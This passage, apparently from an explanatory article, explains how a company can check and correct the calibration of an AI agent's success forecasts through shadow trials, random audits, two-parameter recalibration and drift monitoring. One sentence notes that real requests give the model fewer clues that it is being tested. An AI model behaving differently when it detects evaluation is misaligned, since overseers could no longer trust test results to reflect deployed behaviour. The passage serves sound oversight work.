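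Staff usually check the runs that look suspicious. If they choose runs only by the forecast, the success rate among checked runs with a forecast of 0.9 is still a fair estimate for all such runs, but not if they choose runs that drew complaints. Suppose 90 of 100 runs with that forecast succeed, and staff check ten that drew complaints, of which eight failed. The success rate among the checked runs would be 20%, even though the forecast of 0.9 was calibrated.

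### Checking calibration in use

A company can avoid most of these problems by measuring calibration on its own work, where real requests also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. It should first run a trial in which the system records forecasts but nobody acts on them, because stopping a run based on a forecast would hide how the run would have ended. Ordinary safeguards, such as asking the customer to confirm a change, should stay in place because they will be part of the deployed system. The company should set its definition of success, step limit and waiting period before the trial.

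People then audit a random sample of the runs, ideally without seeing the forecasts. If they check 200 of 2,000 runs and 80% succeeded, the 95% interval around the success rate is about ±0.055. But low forecasts may be rare. If only 5% of runs have a forecast below 0.5, the sample will contain about ten of them. The auditors can check a larger share of these low-forecast runs if they weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

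The next step is to recalibrate on some of the audited runs and test the result on the rest. A curve with two parameters is often enough:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the original forecast and p the corrected one. The formula includes the base-rate correction as a special case. With b = 1 and a = −1.25, it turns 0.8 into 0.53, as in the earlier example. With b = 1 and a = 0, it leaves the forecasts unchanged, which is right when only the share of hard tasks has changed. The company estimates a and b from local outcomes, so it doesn't have to guess which kind of shift occurred. A few dozen labelled runs can be enough to remove a large overall error, though confirming the correction takes many more. If the forecasts no longer rank runs correctly, no increasing curve will fix that, and the company needs a different signal.

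Once people or programs start acting on the forecasts, the company must continue random audits and let a random share of the flagged runs finish wherever that is safe. Between audits, it can track quantities that don't require knowing outcomes, such as the average forecast, the typical run length and the share of runs that hit the step limit. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to audit more runs. But these changes can badly understate the problem. When Zhang and colleagues moved their estimator from MMLU-Pro to HLE, the average forecast fell by only about 0.25, while the success rate fell by about 0.75.

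The company should repeat the trial, at least on a small scale, whenever it changes the model or makes major changes to the prompt, tools or policy. Labels from the old version can still help the company choose which signals to try, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the new version's forecasts are calibrated.
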